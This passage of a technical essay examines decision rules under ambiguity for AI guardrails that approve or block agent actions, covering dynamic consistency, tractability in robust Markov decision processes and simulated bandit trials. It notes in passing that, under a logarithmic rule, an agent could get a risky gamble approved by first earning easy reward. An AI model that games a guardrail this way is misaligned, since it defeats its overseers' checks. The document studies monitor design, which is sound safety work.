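A guardrail can also keep its usual rule and updating method but predict what it will choose later. It works backwards from the end of the task, finds its choice after each possible result, and then picks the best plan that it would carry out. Economists call this consistent planning, an idea from Robert Strotz in the 1950s. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) bases it on people's preferences over decision trees. Consistent planning works with any decision rule and any way of updating, including all four rules.

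In the anomaly example, the guardrail predicts that it will restore the configuration if the test rules out a glitch. Because it wouldn't carry out the quarantine plan, it drops that plan and accepts a worst case of 1/3. It also avoids unnecessary preparation, such as taking the data offline for a quarantine that won't happen.

A guardrail that plans around its later choices reaches the same outcome as one that uses the hull, but the loss is easier to see. The hull scores the quarantine plan at 0, while this guardrail still scores it at 2/3 and so can report that it loses 1/3 by being unable to commit. An operator who sees this can lock in the quarantine before the test runs. Without a lock, the guardrail may refuse useful tests.

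The forecast of later choices must also be right. Reversals can return if the company retrains the guardrail halfway through a task, or rebuilds the credible set from the latest posterior in a way the forecast left out.

### One probability distribution for the evidence

Lim and Park confine the ambiguity to what comes after the evidence. The decision-maker uses a single probability distribution for which evidence will appear, and a cautious rule once it has appeared:

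score of a plan = sum over results of (probability of the result × worst-case expected payoff after that result)

A second version adds up the largest regret after each result, instead of the worst-case payoff, and chooses the plan with the lowest total. Changing the response to one result changes only one term of the total, so the best plan overall is also best after each result, as with averaging.

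Suppose the company's records show that glitches cause a third of anomalies. If the guardrail keeps using the same range of models after the test rules out a glitch, restoring scores 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 and quarantining scores 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. It plans to restore, and does so. But if wrong configurations also cause a third of anomalies, corrupted data must cause the remaining third. That leaves no ambiguity, and each response would work half the time after the test. The guardrail's old range still lets the probability of a wrong configuration vary from 2/9 to 2/3, so this repair also discards a known probability.

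Lim and Park permit this because the models used after the evidence needn't come from Bayes' rule and could, for example, be a confidence region. This is useful when a company has years of records on what its monitors report but no credible prior over the possible causes. A poor estimate of how often each report appears also does limited harm. As long as the guardrail can choose a separate response to every result, the estimate affects only decisions made before the result is in, such as whether to run a test.

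#### Testing whether an old plan is still credible

Lim and Park also give a way to check a plan that a designer chose before seeing any data. A minimax rule can be viewed as one side of a game in which nature picks a probability distribution over the models to make the decision as hard as possible. If the game has an equilibrium, nature's choice is called a least favourable prior, and the minimax rule is the best response to it. Following the rule after the data arrive therefore amounts to treating the posterior from that prior as correct. The designer can calculate this posterior and ask whether a reasonable person could believe it.

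In one of their examples, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on an old treatment and 99 of 100 recover on a new one. The minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by the number of recoveries above half its patients. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule selects the old treatment. Every least favourable prior assumes that the recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2, so the posterior that supports the choice is not believable.

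This example is extreme because the rule was designed for trials that assign patients by a fair coin toss, which would almost never produce groups of 1,000 and 100. Milder cases occur in real data. Lim and Park looked at an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia, which tested whether correcting their beliefs about other men's views made them more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 23% of 30 men signed up after the correction, compared with 6% of 16 men without it. Under minimax regret, the correction would not be used, although its benefit was significant at the 5% level in a standard one-sided test. Lim and Park found 18 such conflicts at the 10% level or better. The subgroups are small and overlap, so this count doesn't show how common conflicts are in practice.

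Minimax regret can also give relevant evidence no weight. Suppose a company tests an update in two environments, each with a standard error of 1 on the measured benefit. The true benefit in production could differ from the true benefit in the first environment by up to 2, and from the true benefit in the second by up to 1. The first test measures a benefit of 5 and the second measures −0.05. With these numbers, Lim and Park's analysis of a similar policy problem implies that a guardrail using minimax regret would base its decision only on the second test and reject the update. Yet the first test suggests a benefit of about 1 even after subtracting 2 for the difference between environments and 1.96 for sampling error.

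The quarantine plan passes this check. It works with probability 2/3 under every split, so a prior is least favourable if it makes restoring no better than that. Such a prior gives corrupted data an average probability of at least 1/3. After the test rules out a glitch, someone who follows the plan must be able to believe that corrupted data are at least as likely as a wrong configuration. The credible range for corrupted data is then 0 to 2/3, so this is believable. If the logs later showed that corruption was very unlikely, that belief would no longer be credible, and the guardrail should refer the case to a human instead of keeping to its plan. Any repair that holds a guardrail to an earlier plan could use a check like this.

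### Restricting φ

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) show in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* that a designer using smooth ambiguity has little choice of curve that will prevent reversals. They study decisions over an endless series of steps, with later payoffs discounted, and impose two requirements. Monotonicity means that a plan is at least as good as another if its total payoff is at least as high in every state. Recursivity means that the decision-maker is dynamically consistent, ignores past payoffs, and ranks plans the same way if everything is postponed by a step. Together, these imply that adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount, so the decision-maker's aversion to ambiguity can't depend on how well things are going.

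Among curved forms of φ, only the exponential one has this property. Suppose instead that φ(x) = ln x and the guardrail weights two models equally. An action with expected payoffs of 100 and 10 under the two models has a certainty equivalent of √(100 × 10) ≈ 32, so the guardrail chooses a sure 40 over it. If the agent has already earned 100 on the same task, the ambiguous action brings the total to √(200 × 110) ≈ 148 and the sure payoff brings it to 140, so the guardrail chooses the ambiguous action. An agent could therefore get a gamble approved by doing some easy, useful work first. With the exponential φ and θ = 0.01, the ambiguous action adds about 45 to whatever the agent has already earned, so the guardrail chooses it over the sure 40 in both cases.

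A designer who wants caution to vary with past success would have to weaken monotonicity or recursivity. Weakening monotonicity could lead the guardrail to reject a plan that is at least as good as the alternative in every state, which is hard to defend in a safety device.

An exponential φ is necessary here but not sufficient. The guardrail in the anomaly example had one, with θ = 3, and still reversed its plan. According to Savochkin and colleagues, smooth ambiguity combines dynamic consistency with consequentialism if there is no ambiguity about which result the test will give, or none about what follows each result. When both are ambiguous, φ has to be exponential and the weights on the models have to meet strict conditions. One condition is that models that give a result different probabilities must still lead to the same ranking of actions after it. The anomaly example violates this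 condition because the split that gives "not a glitch" a probability of 1/3 favours restoring, while the split that gives it a probability of 1 favours quarantining.

Marinacci and colleagues also generalise rectangularity into a condition that applies beyond maxmin: a plan's score before the evidence arrives must be calculable from its scores after each possible result. For averaging, this is the law of iterated expectations. A designer can check for violations by looking for two plans that score the same after every result but differently beforehand. In the anomaly example, quarantining and doing nothing are two such plans if a glitch clears up without help. Under maxmin, both score 0 if the test rules out a glitch and 1 if it finds one, but before the test quarantining scores 2/3 and doing nothing scores 0. No formula can turn the same pair of later scores into both numbers, so the guardrail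 can't be consistent while it uses that set of models and considers only what can still happen.

### What is available for alpha-maxmin and regret

Fewer repairs work for alpha-maxmin. The hull happens to work in the anomaly example, but not in general. Suppose a test has two possible results with completely unknown odds, and α = 0.8. Plan A's expected payoff could be anywhere from 0 to 6 after the first result, and is exactly 4 after the second. Plan B's is exactly 1 after the first, and could be anywhere from 1 to 11 after the second.

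| Plan | Before the test | After the first result | After the second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the set contains every combination of these forecasts, it is rectangular. Even then, the guardrail prefers B before the test but A after either result, because the best and worst cases for a whole plan can come from different branches.

Hanany and Klibanoff's updates don't cover alpha-maxmin in general either, because they require ambiguity aversion and alpha-maxmin gives some weight to the best case. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2011) point out in *When Is Ambiguity-Attitude Constant?* that research on updating has paid less attention to preferences that aren't necessarily averse to ambiguity. Marinacci and colleagues mention consistency conditions for a broader family of rules that includes alpha-maxmin, but these conditions restrict the models and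 α rather than making every combination consistent. The remaining options are to score whole plans or to plan around later choices.

A guardrail that uses minimax regret has more ways to keep to its plan, provided that it keeps the original actions in the benchmark. The hull works when regret is measured state by state, because the rule is then maxmin applied to each payoff minus the best payoff available in that state. This argument fails when regret is measured model by model, because the benchmark then changes with the model. Hanany and Klibanoff extend their plan-preserving updates to regret-based rules, and Lim and Park's second version provides a regret rule that is consistent from the start.

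| Rule | Repair | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | Score whole plans, including ruled-out branches | The guardrail must store its earlier plan and the models' forecasts, and identical situations can get different verdicts |
| Any of the four | Plan around later choices | It may refuse useful tests or settle for a worse plan (a worst case of 1/3 instead of 2/3 in the example) |
| Maxmin, state-by-state regret | Use the rectangular hull | Known probabilities can become ambiguous (1/3 becomes 1/9 to 1), and the hull depends on the order of the tests |
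| Maxmin, minimax regret | Keep only models that support the plan | The guardrail drops models that the evidence doesn't count against |
| Smooth ambiguity | Reweight models to support the plan | The weights no longer show what the evidence says |
| Maxmin, minimax regret | Use one distribution for the evidence and a cautious rule after it | The designer needs credible odds for each result, and may lose other known probabilities |
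| Smooth ambiguity | Use an exponential φ and restrict the weights | Many sets of models don't qualify, including the one in the example |

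## Which rules can be computed one step at a time

The repairs above assume that the guardrail can find the plan its rule ranks highest. That was easy in the anomaly example, with its two plans, but an agent that works for hours may face thousands of decisions. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) test their methods on a drone that has seven possible actions at each position in a small grid. The problem has 98 states and more than 10^80 plans, even counting only those that always take the same action in the same state. No guardrail can score them all, so it matters whether a rule lets the guardrail build the best plan from small calculations.

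### Planning backwards from later steps

The standard description of a long task is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for each step. A state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

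Dynamic programming finds the best plan by giving each state a value, which is the expected total reward from then on:

value of a state = highest, over actions, of (expected reward now + γ × average value of the next state)

The guardrail starts with rough values and recalculates them until they stop changing. Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes cut it at least a hundredfold. This gives one approved action per state, so the guardrail doesn't have to store how the agent reached that state, and an auditor can check each decision separately.

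A robust Markov decision process extends this method to maxmin. Each state has a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single list, and the guardrail uses the worst of them at every state. This gives the correct maxmin value if the whole set is convex and rectangular. Otherwise, the calculation can combine worst cases that can't occur together. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) gives the example of navigating through unknown ocean currents. The current in one place is good evidence about the current nearby, but using the worst case at every state means choosing the least favorable current at each point separately.

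### One unknown model, or a new one at each step

A guardrail may be unsure about something that stays the same throughout a task, such as whether another program still reads some records, or about something that varies from step to step, such as which of many users will send the next request. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, between a model that is drawn once and kept and one that is redrawn independently at each step.

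The difference can be large. Suppose a disaster happens only if a monitor misses a fault three times in a row. Under one model the monitor never misses, under another it misses 60% of the time, and each model has a weight of 50%. If the same model applies throughout, the probability of three misses is half of 0.6³, or 10.8%. If the model is instead redrawn with those weights each time, each miss has a probability of 30%, and the probability of three is 0.3³, or 2.7%. A guardrail that uses the same posterior predictive at every step, without updating its weights, computes the second figure, so it underestimates the risk by a factor of four if the monitor's quality is actually fixed.

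For maxmin with a convex, rectangular set, the value is the same whether the model is fixed or redrawn, because the worst model for a state is just as bad each time the agent returns to it. Averaging is easy when the model is redrawn, since the guardrail can replace all the models with their average and plan as usual. When the model is fixed, finding the plan with the best average is NP-hard, even with just two equally weighted models, so no known method solves every such problem in polynomial time.

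### An example with two states

Benyamine and colleagues use a process with no choices to illustrate the problem. In guardrail terms, suppose a job earns 1 at every step while it runs. After each step, it keeps running with probability X and otherwise stops for good. X is fixed but unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The discount factor is 1/2.

If X were known, the job's value would be 1 + X/2 + X²/4 + …, which equals 1/(1 − X/2). Averaging this over all values of X gives 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. Dynamic programming doesn't work here, because putting this value into the right-hand side of the equation returns a different number. The average probability of continuing is 1/2, so one step gives 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1.386, or about 1.347.

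The same check works for other rules:

| Rule | Value of the whole job | After one recursive step |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 1 | 1 |
| Best case | 2 | 2 |
| Averaging | 1.386 | 1.347 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| Smooth ambiguity, θ = 1 | 1.349 | 1.318 |

Averaging fails because the recursive step ignores what the guardrail would have learned. If the job is still running after one step, X is probably high, and the expected value from then on is about 1.545, not 1.386. Using 1.545 in the equation gives the correct total. Averaging is therefore dynamically consistent, but only if the guardrail tracks its updated weights as well as the state. Without those weights, repeating the recursive step leads to 4/3, which is the right value only if X is redrawn at every step.

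### Only the extremes survive

Benyamine and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. They consider rules that score a plan using only the distribution of its expected returns across the models. The score must be monotone, meaning that a plan never scores lower than another if its expected return is at least as high under every model. They ask which of these rules satisfy the step-by-step equations in every problem where the set of models is convex and the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about the others.

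If the score must be monotone and the model is fixed, only the pure worst-case and pure best-case rules can be computed one step at a time. If the model is redrawn at each step, plain averaging can be too. If the score must instead change smoothly with the distribution, only averaging works when the model is redrawn, and no rule works when it is fixed.

#### How the proof works

The proof derives three properties by applying the equations to one small process in which the agent moves to one of two states, each with its own uncertain payoff.

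Discounting multiplies later payoffs by γ, so the equations work only if multiplying every payoff by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. The exponential form of smooth ambiguity doesn't meet this condition. When every payoff in the server-update table grew tenfold, Allow's certainty equivalent fell from 42 to about −770 instead of rising to 420.

**Additivity** requires the score for the sum of two independent uncertain payoffs to equal the sum of their scores. This excludes value at risk, which scores a plan by a low percentile of its returns. If a payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its 10th percentile is 0.1. For the sum of two such independent payoffs, it is about 0.45, not 0.2, because both are rarely low at once. Value at risk does satisfy additivity in the two-state example, which has only one unknown. Expected shortfall fails for a similar reason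 to value at risk.

Mu and colleagues (2024) proved that any monotone, additive score must be a weighted mix of exponential certainty equivalents with different values of θ, including negative ones, which favour ambiguity. The extreme values of θ correspond to the worst and best cases, and zero corresponds to the average. The scaling condition excludes all other values of θ, so the score must be a mix of the worst case, the average and the best case.

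**Multiplicativity.** The value of possibly reaching a state is the probability of getting there multiplied by the value once there. If both are uncertain, independent and never negative, the score of their product has to equal the product of their scores. Suppose both are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each then has a worst case of 0, an average of 1/2 and a best case of 1, while their product has a worst case of 0, an average of 1/4 and a best case of 1. If a mix puts weight a on the average and b on the best case, multiplicativity requires

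(a/2 + b)² = a/4 + b

This holds only if one of the three has all the weight. For alpha-maxmin, a is 0 and b is 1 − α, so (1 − α)² must equal 1 − α, which means α is 0 or 1. The two-state example then rules out averaging when the model is fixed.

#### What this means for a guardrail

Much of a guardrail's uncertainty is about fixed facts, such as whether an update contains a fault. For this kind of uncertainty, maxmin is the only rule in the theorem that a safety device could use without extra memory, since nobody would want a guardrail that assumes the best case. Alpha-maxmin with an α strictly between 0 and 1 fails in both cases, as do exponential smooth ambiguity and value at risk. Marinacci and colleagues' requirements allowed an exponential φ with suitable weights on the models, but this theorem requires the equations to hold in every problem of the class.

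Maxmin is simple to compute, but it doesn't learn. Its best plan can take the same action whenever a state recurs, so a thousand uneventful steps don't change which actions the guardrail approves. If the guardrail drops models from the credible set as evidence comes in, it also has to keep track of which models remain, and the simple equations no longer apply.

A rule that doesn't satisfy the equations in general may satisfy them in a particular task. The theorem also doesn't prove that every other rule is hard to compute. Value-at-risk planning is NP-hard, but Benyamine and colleagues list the difficulty of planning with the exponential rule as unknown.

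### Minimax regret

The theorem doesn't cover minimax regret, because a plan's regret depends on what other plans could achieve under each model, not only on the plan's own returns.

Regret breaks down into steps when there is only one model. It is the expected total of the gaps in value between each action taken and the best action in that state, with later gaps discounted if rewards are. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, used this to plan against the worst model at each step, and claimed that the result was exact when the uncertainties were independent. Rigter later withdrew that claim, so the method is an approximation. The gap at one state depends on the best value achievable from later states, and therefore on how the model describes them, so gaps at different states can be linked even when the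 transition probabilities are independent.

Engelen and colleagues show that finding the plan with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. This is true even when the uncertainty about each action in each state is independent of the rest, which is the condition that makes maxmin easy. Merely checking whether a given plan's regret stays below a limit is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as proving that a set of logical constraints has no solution. A computer can solve both problems with a reasonable amount of memory, but it may need an impractical amount of time.

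One of the paper's examples shows that the largest regret can occur between the extreme models. Suppose a request fails with unknown probability x and is otherwise worth 2 one step later. One plan retries after a failure, which takes an extra step, and the other gives up. With γ = 1/2, retrying is better by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This difference is zero at x = 0, where nothing fails, and at x = 1, where retrying never helps. It is largest, about 0.072, when x is about 0.54. A guardrail that checked only the two extreme models would therefore conclude that giving up has no regret. With maxmin, the worst case in a problem like this is always at an extreme.

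#### Preparing several plans

Engelen and colleagues suggest preparing a small portfolio of plans, each suited to a different part of the range of models, and choosing among them as evidence arrives. In a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling and air pressure, the largest regret they found was 14.3 with one plan, 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. Building the portfolios took about 46 minutes on a laptop.

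These figures apply only if the guardrail already knows which plan in the portfolio is best. Identifying that plan took many trial runs. After 10,000 runs of 100 steps each, only about half the tests had identified the best of ten plans, although the plans chosen were almost as good as the best. That many trials may be practical for setting a thermostat in a simulator, but not where a bad plan could destroy a customer's data. For a guardrail, a portfolio makes most sense if the company can identify the right plan from logs or tests on isolated copies.

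### Ways around the theorem

Benyamine and colleagues describe three ways to use other rules.

The most natural fix is to add memory to the state. For averaging, the guardrail can store its current weights on the models, which restores the step-by-step equations. But recording those weights to the nearest percentage point multiplies the number of states by 5,151 for three models and by about 4 trillion for ten. Other rules need different information. When the model is known and only the outcomes are random, planners can handle expected shortfall by recording the reward so far, and an exponential rule by recording the time step. Benyamine and colleagues think similar additions might work when the model is uncertain, but leave this open.

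Another way is to nest the rule, applying it at every step to the current reward plus the discounted score of what follows. This guarantees step-by-step equations but changes what the rule measures. In the two-state example, alpha-maxmin with α = 0.8 gives a score of 1.2 when applied once to the whole job, but about 1.11 when nested, because nesting applies the pessimism again at each step. A designer who chose α for single decisions would therefore get a more cautious guardrail than intended. A nested score can also depend on the order in which rewards arrive, which makes it harder to explain to an operator.

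The guardrail can also skip the equations and search for a good plan directly, making small changes to a plan and keeping those that improve its overall score. This works with any rule whose score the guardrail can estimate well enough to tell which changes help. But the search may stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan is much better. The best plan may also depend on the task's history, so a search limited to plans that depend only on the current state could miss it.

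This may be unnecessary for short tasks, because a guardrail with three models and a few dozen possible plans can score every plan.

### Learning which set of models is right

So far, the guardrail has known its set of models from the start. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study a learner that has to learn the set from experience. Each of its hypotheses allows a set of probabilities for every action. In one of their examples, a household robot can predict its own movements fairly well, but can only narrow down what people might do. Nature may pick any probabilities the true hypothesis allows, and may change them each round in response to what the learner has done.

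They measure success by the learner's total shortfall from the payoff that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. This shortfall is also called regret, but it differs from the regret in minimax regret. For tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, repeated T times, they prove that it grows no faster than about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per task therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times more experience reduces it tenfold. The best earlier bound would shrink only by a factor of about 4.6. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well.

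*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a much simpler case. A bandit is a repeated choice with no changing state, like choosing between slot machines. In the paper's version, actions and outcomes are points inside a ball of any dimension, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. The algorithm's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly like √T.

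Small changes make the problem NP-hard, for example if the outcomes are points in a simplex, the shape formed by all lists of probabilities that add up to 1. In most of the hard cases, finding the best action is difficult even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. But in one case planning is easy and learning is still hard, so a rule that a guardrail can compute efficiently for a known set may be impractical when the guardrail has to discover the set.

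The efficient algorithm also takes risks that may be unacceptable for a guardrail. It starts with a narrow guess about what could happen, picks the action with the best worst case within that guess, and widens the guess when outcomes fall outside it. This keeps it from blocking everything and never learning, as maxmin can, but it discovers some dangers only by encountering them. A shortfall that grows like √T is acceptable when mistakes are small and reversible, but the bound does not rule out a single irreversible mistake.

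## What trials over many steps have found

The theory doesn't settle how much the choice of rule matters once decisions follow one another and evidence builds up. A handful of trials have looked at this, mostly in small simulated games. Several compare one or two of the rules with plain averaging, but no trial seems to have run all four rules on the same task or compared smooth ambiguity with the other three.

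### A bandit that explodes

In their 2024 paper on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent can see the features but not the list, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories, one for each possible list. It starts with equal weights on all of them and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every pull.

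An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. If a single reward is above a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends early. The threshold is about 4.1, the average reward from the best arm in a typical game. An arm that averages 4 therefore explodes on nearly half its pulls, one that averages 3 on about 13%, and one that averages 2 on fewer than 2%. The most profitable arms are the most dangerous, and the agent favours arms that look profitable.

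Before each pull, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated probability of exploding is above the harm threshold C. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with each of four kinds of guardrail. One used the highest estimate in the credible set, another the test for independent data, and a third the posterior predictive. The fourth was given the hidden list.

The first guardrail's behaviour depended heavily on the credibility cut-off κ. With κ near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward. All 1,024 theories have equal weight before the first pull, so a κ below about 0.001 keeps all of them, including the theory that every feature pays. With C at 10%, the guardrail then blocks every arm that has three or more features. In about 57% of episodes, all ten arms have at least three, so the episode ends before the first pull.

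With κ near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. Up to a point, the agent earned more reward by taking the extra risk. But with C at 10%, it earned less at the highest cut-offs because explosions ended too many episodes early.

Intermediate values of κ did about as well as averaging, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. This is disappointing for a method designed to be more careful than averaging. Ties may be part of the reason. With κ = 0.1 and equal weights, the credible set at the first pull contains only ten of the 1,024 theories, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. Until the evidence separates the theories, the guardrail uses the worst case in a small, arbitrary sample.

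The test for independent data was about as cautious as a very low κ, although neither of its assumptions held in this game. The guardrail that knew the hidden list had almost no deaths when C was small, but many when C was 10%. A threshold of 10% per pull allows a lot of risk over an episode, since 25 pulls at a 10% risk each would lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

#### Too low for the arms that matter

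Bengio and colleagues also checked the harm estimates directly, using an agent that pulled arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger values of κ, the highest credible estimate exceeded the true probability of harm much more often than the theory guarantees. (With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theory guarantees nothing once κ is above about 0.001.)

This good record came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large κ usually gave an estimate that was too low. One likely reason is that an arm is dangerous when its reward is unusually high, and a typical theory predicts a reward closer to the average until there is enough data to correct it. A guardrail can therefore usually overestimate harm and still underestimate it for the actions it exists to stop, so tests should look at dangerous actions separately.

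The game also favours averaging. Each episode draws the hidden list at random with equal odds, which matches the agent's starting prior, so its weights are right. The true theory is always among the 1,024, and the computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Under these conditions, a worst-case rule has drawbacks but little chance to make up for them.

### A trap and a badly wrong prior

Aryal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the weights are wrong. In their two-armed bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000.

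The reported figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of the loss on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm would then average 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm.

The averaging agent has a prior on the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent uses maxmin to choose between the safe and risky families, but within each family it averages over which arm is better. Regret is the agent's expected total shortfall over the run, compared with someone who knows the true world. "Mostly risky" means that 99% of worlds are risky, and "mostly safe" means that 1% are.

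| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly risky | Maxmin | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Averaging, 99% prior on risky | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Mostly risky | Averaging, 1% prior on risky | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Mostly safe | Maxmin | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Mostly safe | Averaging, 1% prior on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

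The agent with the wrong prior keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe, which proves that the world is risky. Until then, each uneventful pull makes the agent slightly more confident that the world is safe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 63%, close to the 65% observed.

Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a model at random, in proportion to the models' weights, and acts as if it were true. This didn't help. With the wrong prior, 64.5% of runs still had a catastrophe. With the right prior the rate was 7.5%, higher than for the agent that took the best-looking arm.

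Maxmin and averaging with the right prior get identical results. Neither arm is worth more in a risky world than in a safe one, so maxmin always acts as if the world were risky. Averaging with a 99% prior on the risky world has almost the same effect. In this trial, maxmin beats averaging only when the prior is bad.

The prior also had to be very bad to cause this much harm. If the weight on a risky world is q, the better arm seems to be worth 0.7 − 10q, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 once q is above 4%. A designer's starting weight of 10% or 20% would have been far too low for a world that is risky 99% of the time, but the agent would still have avoided the trap in most runs.

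#### The price in safe worlds

In mostly safe worlds, maxmin had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for averaging. When there is no trap, the worse arm gives 0.4 less reward per pull, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled it 99 times out of 100. The agent soon learned which arm gave more reward and then avoided it, so it never got the evidence that would have shown that arm to be safe. A maxmin guardrail that blocks an update instead of testing it has the same problem.

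At the median, maxmin lost about 40 in safe worlds and saved 600 in risky ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if risky worlds are reasonably common but not if they are very rare, so a designer needs some idea of the odds to judge it, even though maxmin was supposed to remove that need.

The catastrophe rates are based on small counts. They are all multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 runs per condition. If that is the number, 4.0% is eight runs, and the difference between 0% and 1.5% in mostly safe worlds is only three runs.

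### The other rules on the same trap

The trap bandit is simple enough that we can work out what the remaining rules would do. The table assumes that the agent already knows which arm gives the higher reward and treats each pull as a separate decision. It shows when each rule would avoid that arm, for the original loss of 1,000 and for a loss of 50.

| Rule | Avoids the arm if the loss is 1,000 | Avoids the arm if the loss is 50 |
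|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Weight on risky above 4% | Weight on risky above 80% |
| Maxmin | Always | Always |
| Alpha-maxmin | α above 0.04 | α above 0.8 |
| Smooth ambiguity, 1% weight on risky | θ above about 0.24 | θ above about 46 |
| Minimax regret | Always | Never |

With the larger loss, all four rules behave like maxmin at almost any setting. Even smooth ambiguity with the wrong prior avoids the trap at a moderate θ, because the exponential curve gives so much weight to a model that predicts a very bad outcome. All of these rules would also give up the same amount in safe worlds.

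With the smaller loss, the suspect arm is worth 0.2 per pull in a risky world, only 0.1 less than the other arm, while avoiding it in a safe world still gives up 0.4 per pull. Minimax regret therefore now selects the suspect arm, while maxmin still selects the other. A trial meant to distinguish the four rules would need moderate losses like this one as well as catastrophic ones.

Most of the evidence on smooth ambiguity consists of such calculations. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) applies the exponential formula to the expected cost of a long plan across models. It illustrates this with a worked example from statistics that does not test the formula against other rules.

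### A range that never narrows

In another of their experiments, Aryal and colleagues told the agent only a range for each arm's probability of giving a reward of 1. The range was 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. Both probabilities were chosen again before every pull, and the agent didn't know how, so it couldn't rule out that an opponent was choosing them.

Maxmin always pulls arm 2, because its worst case is 0.4 rather than 0.3. Alpha-maxmin does the same for every α, because arm 2's worst and best cases are both 0.1 higher.

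Minimax regret gives a different answer if the agent may choose at random. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the best mixture of two actions. It depends on how far each arm could turn out to be ahead of the other. Arm 2 can be ahead by at most 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and arm 1 by at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so

probability of pulling arm 2 = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 5/8

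This makes the agent's average loss per pull the same in both cases. If arm 1 is better by 0.3, the agent loses 5/8 × 0.3 = 0.1875. If arm 2 is better by 0.5, it loses 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875.

| Policy | Guaranteed average reward | Largest regret per pull |
|---|---|---|
| Always arm 2 (maxmin) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Arm 2 with probability 5/8 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |
| Always arm 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Randomising cuts the largest regret by more than a third and lowers the guaranteed reward by less than a tenth. It works only if whatever sets the probabilities can't see the coin toss first. A minimax-regret agent that can't randomise pulls arm 2 every time, as a maxmin agent does.

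Aryal and colleagues report that the maxmin agent had a better worst case than the averaging agents, each of which was certain that the truth lay at one corner of the range. The bad result came from an averaging agent that was certain arm 1 was better. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also have pulled arm 2. The experiment therefore illustrates how much can depend on the prior, but it doesn't show that a sensible prior does badly.

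#### Why the agent doesn't learn

If arm 1 gave a reward 70% of the time and arm 2 only 40%, the maxmin agent would still pull arm 2 every time and miss about 300 rewards over a thousand pulls. This is correct under its assumptions, because past pulls carry no information about the next one and an opponent could make arm 1 look attractive, then lower its odds when the agent switches.

The agent fails to learn because its set of models lets the odds change at every step. In the trap bandit, the same kind of agent did learn which arm gave the higher reward, because the odds were fixed and the agent averaged over the possibilities within each family. If a designer treats a fixed fact as something that might change at every step, the guardrail will never learn it, even if its decision rule could have used the evidence.

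But maxmin can fail even when the odds are fixed. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because it can lead someone to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. Manski proved in 2004 that this happens even in a standard randomised trial of two treatments, where maxmin picks the same treatment whatever the data. *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* (2025) gives maxmin's inability to represent learning as a reason to use smooth ambiguity instead.

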